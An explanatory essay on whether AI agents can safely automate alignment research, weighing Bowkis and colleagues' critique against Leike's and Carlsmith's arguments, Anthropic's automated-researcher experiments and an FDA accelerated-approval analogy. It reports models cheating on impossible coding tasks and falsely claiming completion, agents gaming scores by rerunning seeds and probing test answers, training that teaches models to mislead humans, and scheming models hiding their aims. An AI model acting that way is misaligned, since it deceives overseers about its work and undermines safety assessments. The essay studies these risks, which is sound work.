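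There is less evidence that people judge such things badly. Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science, including the long acceptance of the aether, and note that researchers correct errors less effectively in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. But nobody has measured how often alignment researchers misjudge a result. The closest evidence in machine learning is probably Si and colleagues' finding that experts' early ratings of research ideas only weakly predicted later ratings. Bowkis and colleagues define the troublesome tasks as those that people judge badly, so the open question is how many important tasks fit that definition.

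Experiments support the claim about training more directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training raised approval but barely improved correctness. Current models also misreport their work without being asked to. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

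They expect agents to make some mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Agents' work may contain fewer errors after review than humans' work if agents make fewer errors, even if those errors are harder to spot. Suppose 30 of 100 human papers are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 6. If 10 of 100 agent-written papers are wrong and reviewers catch only 30% of them, 7 remain. If only 5 are wrong, 3 or 4 remain, and the agents' work is more reliable after review. Bowkis and colleagues say only that agents' work could contain more errors after review, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

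The last step depends on the kind of failure. If a deployed model flatters its users, people will notice and the developer can retrain it. But a scheming model hides its aims, so months of good behaviour in deployment would be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Ten papers with a shared assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when each paper behind it is sound and honest about its uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

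They give no numbers, but some invented ones show how much this matters. Suppose that if the agent is scheming, each paper has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that it isn't. If the papers err independently, the chance that all ten mislead is

$$0.1^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Each paper could be wrong 10% of the time overall, with a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false and that all ten papers mislead as a result. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times what it would be if their errors were independent.

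Suppose the developer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, and that papers about a safe agent always report that it is safe.

| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| One favourable paper | 2.4% |
| Ten favourable papers, treated as independent | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten favourable papers that share the assumption | 1.2% |

Ten papers therefore only halve the risk that remains after one, and another ten would hardly reduce it further. Testing the assumption would help much more. If the developer could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 5% to 1%, the risk would fall from 1.2% to about 0.25%.

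People will probably know that AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight, and the main harm may then be that a great deal of research changes few minds. But it is difficult to correct for a shared assumption by trusting each paper less. A developer who gave each paper a 50% chance of misleading, and still assumed independence, would put the chance that all ten mislead at 0.1%. To arrive at 5%, the developer would have to give each paper a 74% chance of misleading.

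Some dependencies are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others come from agents that share training data or reviewers who share biases, and checking the papers in pairs may not reveal them. Suppose the first two papers each mislead half the time, independently, and the third misleads exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers look independent, but all three mislead together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

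A developer can simplify the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of.

### Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation

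Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the best-known case for automating alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can let AI produce the work and spend their time evaluating it. For example, comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one.

Leike's example from research is the NeurIPS conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. However, chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement in 2021, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike says the example supports his claim only for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

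Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would have the same problem, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good argument against the view that human evaluation is worthless. But a safety assessment needs evaluation to be accurate enough, not just easier than production. Leike and Bowkis and colleagues could both be right, since evaluating research can take a hundredth of the effort of producing it and still miss a fatal error.

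Leike's own exceptions resemble decisions made before correctness can be known. Buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, so the market is full of poor ones. Work designed to deceive is harder to evaluate than honest work, and his example is training code with a backdoor hidden in its random numbers. He also isn't sure that evaluating code is easier than writing it when the evaluator can't run it. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system can't try it out first either.

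In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable, but acknowledges that several early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated on tests.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Reviewers of human research rarely rely on the paper alone. They usually also have reason to believe that the author was trying to get it right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the use of such evidence process-focused evaluation, and calls examining the work itself output-focused evaluation. For example, a manager whose checks catch only accidental bugs can still rely on an employee's code if there is good evidence that the employee isn't hiding bugs on purpose.

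Reviewer approval can be combined with evidence about the agent. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct reports and 50% of incorrect ones. If 30% of an agent's reports are incorrect, an approved report is correct 81% of the time. If evidence about the agent shows that only 5% are incorrect, an approved report is correct 97% of the time. That evidence might come from the agent's record on similar tasks or from tools that help researchers see what it is trying to do. A scheming agent could falsify its record, and perhaps also what the tools show.

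Carlsmith also divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. The first aims to improve a number. The second, which he calls normal science, can test its claims with experiments or mathematics. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, which he compares to biology or physics, and wants to use that work to help people get better at evaluating the conceptual part.

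Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that this would be enough, because somebody still has to combine the experiments into a safety assessment. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, people may be able to do the remaining conceptual work themselves; otherwise, they will need help from agents whose conceptual work they can't reliably evaluate.

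### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two experiments connected with Anthropic show what agents can do when a number measures success. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem imitates people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

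$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

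The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably too high. Some trained a model with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Some worked out the answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had tried to make the problem hard to cheat on, but they had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

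Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47, still about double the human result, on judging code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The team then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. That method had scored 0.78 on the chatbot answers, but it improved the larger model's result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tested only this method at that scale and suspect they applied it poorly, so this isn't strong evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models.

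The second experiment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) and covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers kept another benchmark secret and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

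For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The researchers chose one leading method for each behaviour and found these methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all comparisons under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

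These are much better tests than a rising score alone, but they have gaps. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of about 10 points. The models' instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents' best methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

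They also had a model look for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods was among the 39, but the model could have missed cases, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade it.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment is the closest to the plan Bowkis and colleagues criticise, because a current model was working on a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so that score isn't an independent test of the result.

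Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible reviewer, decides whether a method works. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to research that people struggle to evaluate. An agent can't optimise against a failure that no benchmark measures, and a benchmark is itself a stand-in for how a model will behave once deployed. So the experiments don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, but they show that agents can take over a useful part of alignment research.

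### Generalising from tasks that people can check

If people can't grade a task reliably, a developer can train an agent on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may understand why models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict their flawed results.

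To validate this approach, a developer needs to know how the agent does on the task that people can't grade. Carlsmith suggests working up to this in stages. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, the developer trains the agent on level 1 and tests it on level 2. Success is evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would carry over to level 3. The evidence is stronger if the result holds in many subjects and researchers understand why, but the conclusion about level 3 is still an extrapolation.

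The developer can also test the agent on finished research it hasn't seen. An agent trained only on easy-to-grade tasks would have to reach conclusions that later experiments confirmed, including in cases where the obvious conclusion turned out to be wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents' best method kept nearly all of its advantage on mathematics but lost about half of it on code, which is a reason to test across several domains.

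### Breaking a judgement into easier parts

The other approach, scalable oversight, is to help people grade the hard task itself. In a debate, for example, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge only has to decide the point that would settle the dispute. Leike reports an encouraging early result: a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. He notes that the task wasn't hard for people, and people who find more flaws can still miss the one that matters.

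Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement. In a safety assessment, one might be how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing up the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The answers also have to be combined. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 separate judgements, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, all 20 are right only 67% of the time. If the mistakes all occur in the same cases, that rises to 98%. Shared mistakes therefore make this conclusion more reliable, although they made the one based on the ten papers much less reliable. A method that ignores them can overestimate or underestimate reliability, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods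 don't handle them satisfactorily.

This approach is easier to validate than generalisation. Carlsmith proposes having an AI that knows string theory help physicists who don't, and seeing whether the physicists can reproduce recent results that the AI hasn't seen. The developer would compare their accuracy with and without help. The test should include cases in which the AI argues for a false answer, because help that makes people more confident in everything would seem to work if every answer were true. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. For a safety assessment, some of the errors should be mistaken assumptions shared by many papers.

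Ye and Benton address only the shortage of expert time. On their experiment-planning task, regularly retraining the reward model on fresh expert assessments produced as much improvement as training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many assessments. But if the expert is systematically wrong, the reward model will only learn the expert's current mistakes from fresh assessments.

### Accelerated drug approval

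Drug regulators also have to decide before they know the true outcome. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a surrogate endpoint that researchers haven't validated if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients with a serious disease. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, or the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Confirmation can take a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes how the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 against the advice of its own scientific staff. The approval relied on a small trial that had shown a slight rise in dystrophin, a muscle protein. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and the Federation reports that no completed study had confirmed a benefit to patients. If dystrophin is a poor surrogate, the case for all four drugs fails, just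 as the ten papers would all fail if their shared assumption were false.

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it affected levels of amyloid, a protein in the brain. The agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the main trials. It is not unusual for a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome itself, to be this weak. In a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tested surrogates for cancer drugs, only one study found a strong correlation with survival.

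The Federation points out that a company whose drug is already on sale has little incentive to run a study that might discredit the surrogate. The same is true of an AI developer that has already deployed a system. After aducanumab's approval, Medicare, the US government's insurance programme, restricted coverage of such drugs to patients in approved trials. A developer could similarly limit a new system to uses that produce evidence about its safety, and an outside body could decide when to extend those uses.

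### Withdrawal when the error may be irreversible

Withdrawing a drug protects everyone who would have taken it later, though it doesn't help the patients already harmed. A developer can withdraw an AI system by shutting it down, as long as people still control it. The developer would also have to recheck any research the system produced and any later system it helped to assess.

A confirmatory trial has a similar limit. The developer can start with uses in which mistakes are recoverable and set stopping conditions in advance, which would catch many ordinary failures. But a scheming system might behave well until it had the opportunity to do serious harm, and the developer can't safely give it that opportunity in a trial.

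The developer therefore needs less evidence of safety before deployment if withdrawing the system later could prevent much of the harm. Suppose deploying a dangerous system would do 1,000 times as much harm as deploying a safe one would do good. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. If withdrawal could prevent 90% of the harm, the limit would rise to about 1%.

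The ten papers with a shared assumption left a risk of 1.2%, which is too high whether or not withdrawal works. A developer who treated the papers as independent would estimate almost no risk. Testing the assumption until it had only a 1% chance of being false would lower the risk to 0.25%, which is low enough only if withdrawal works.
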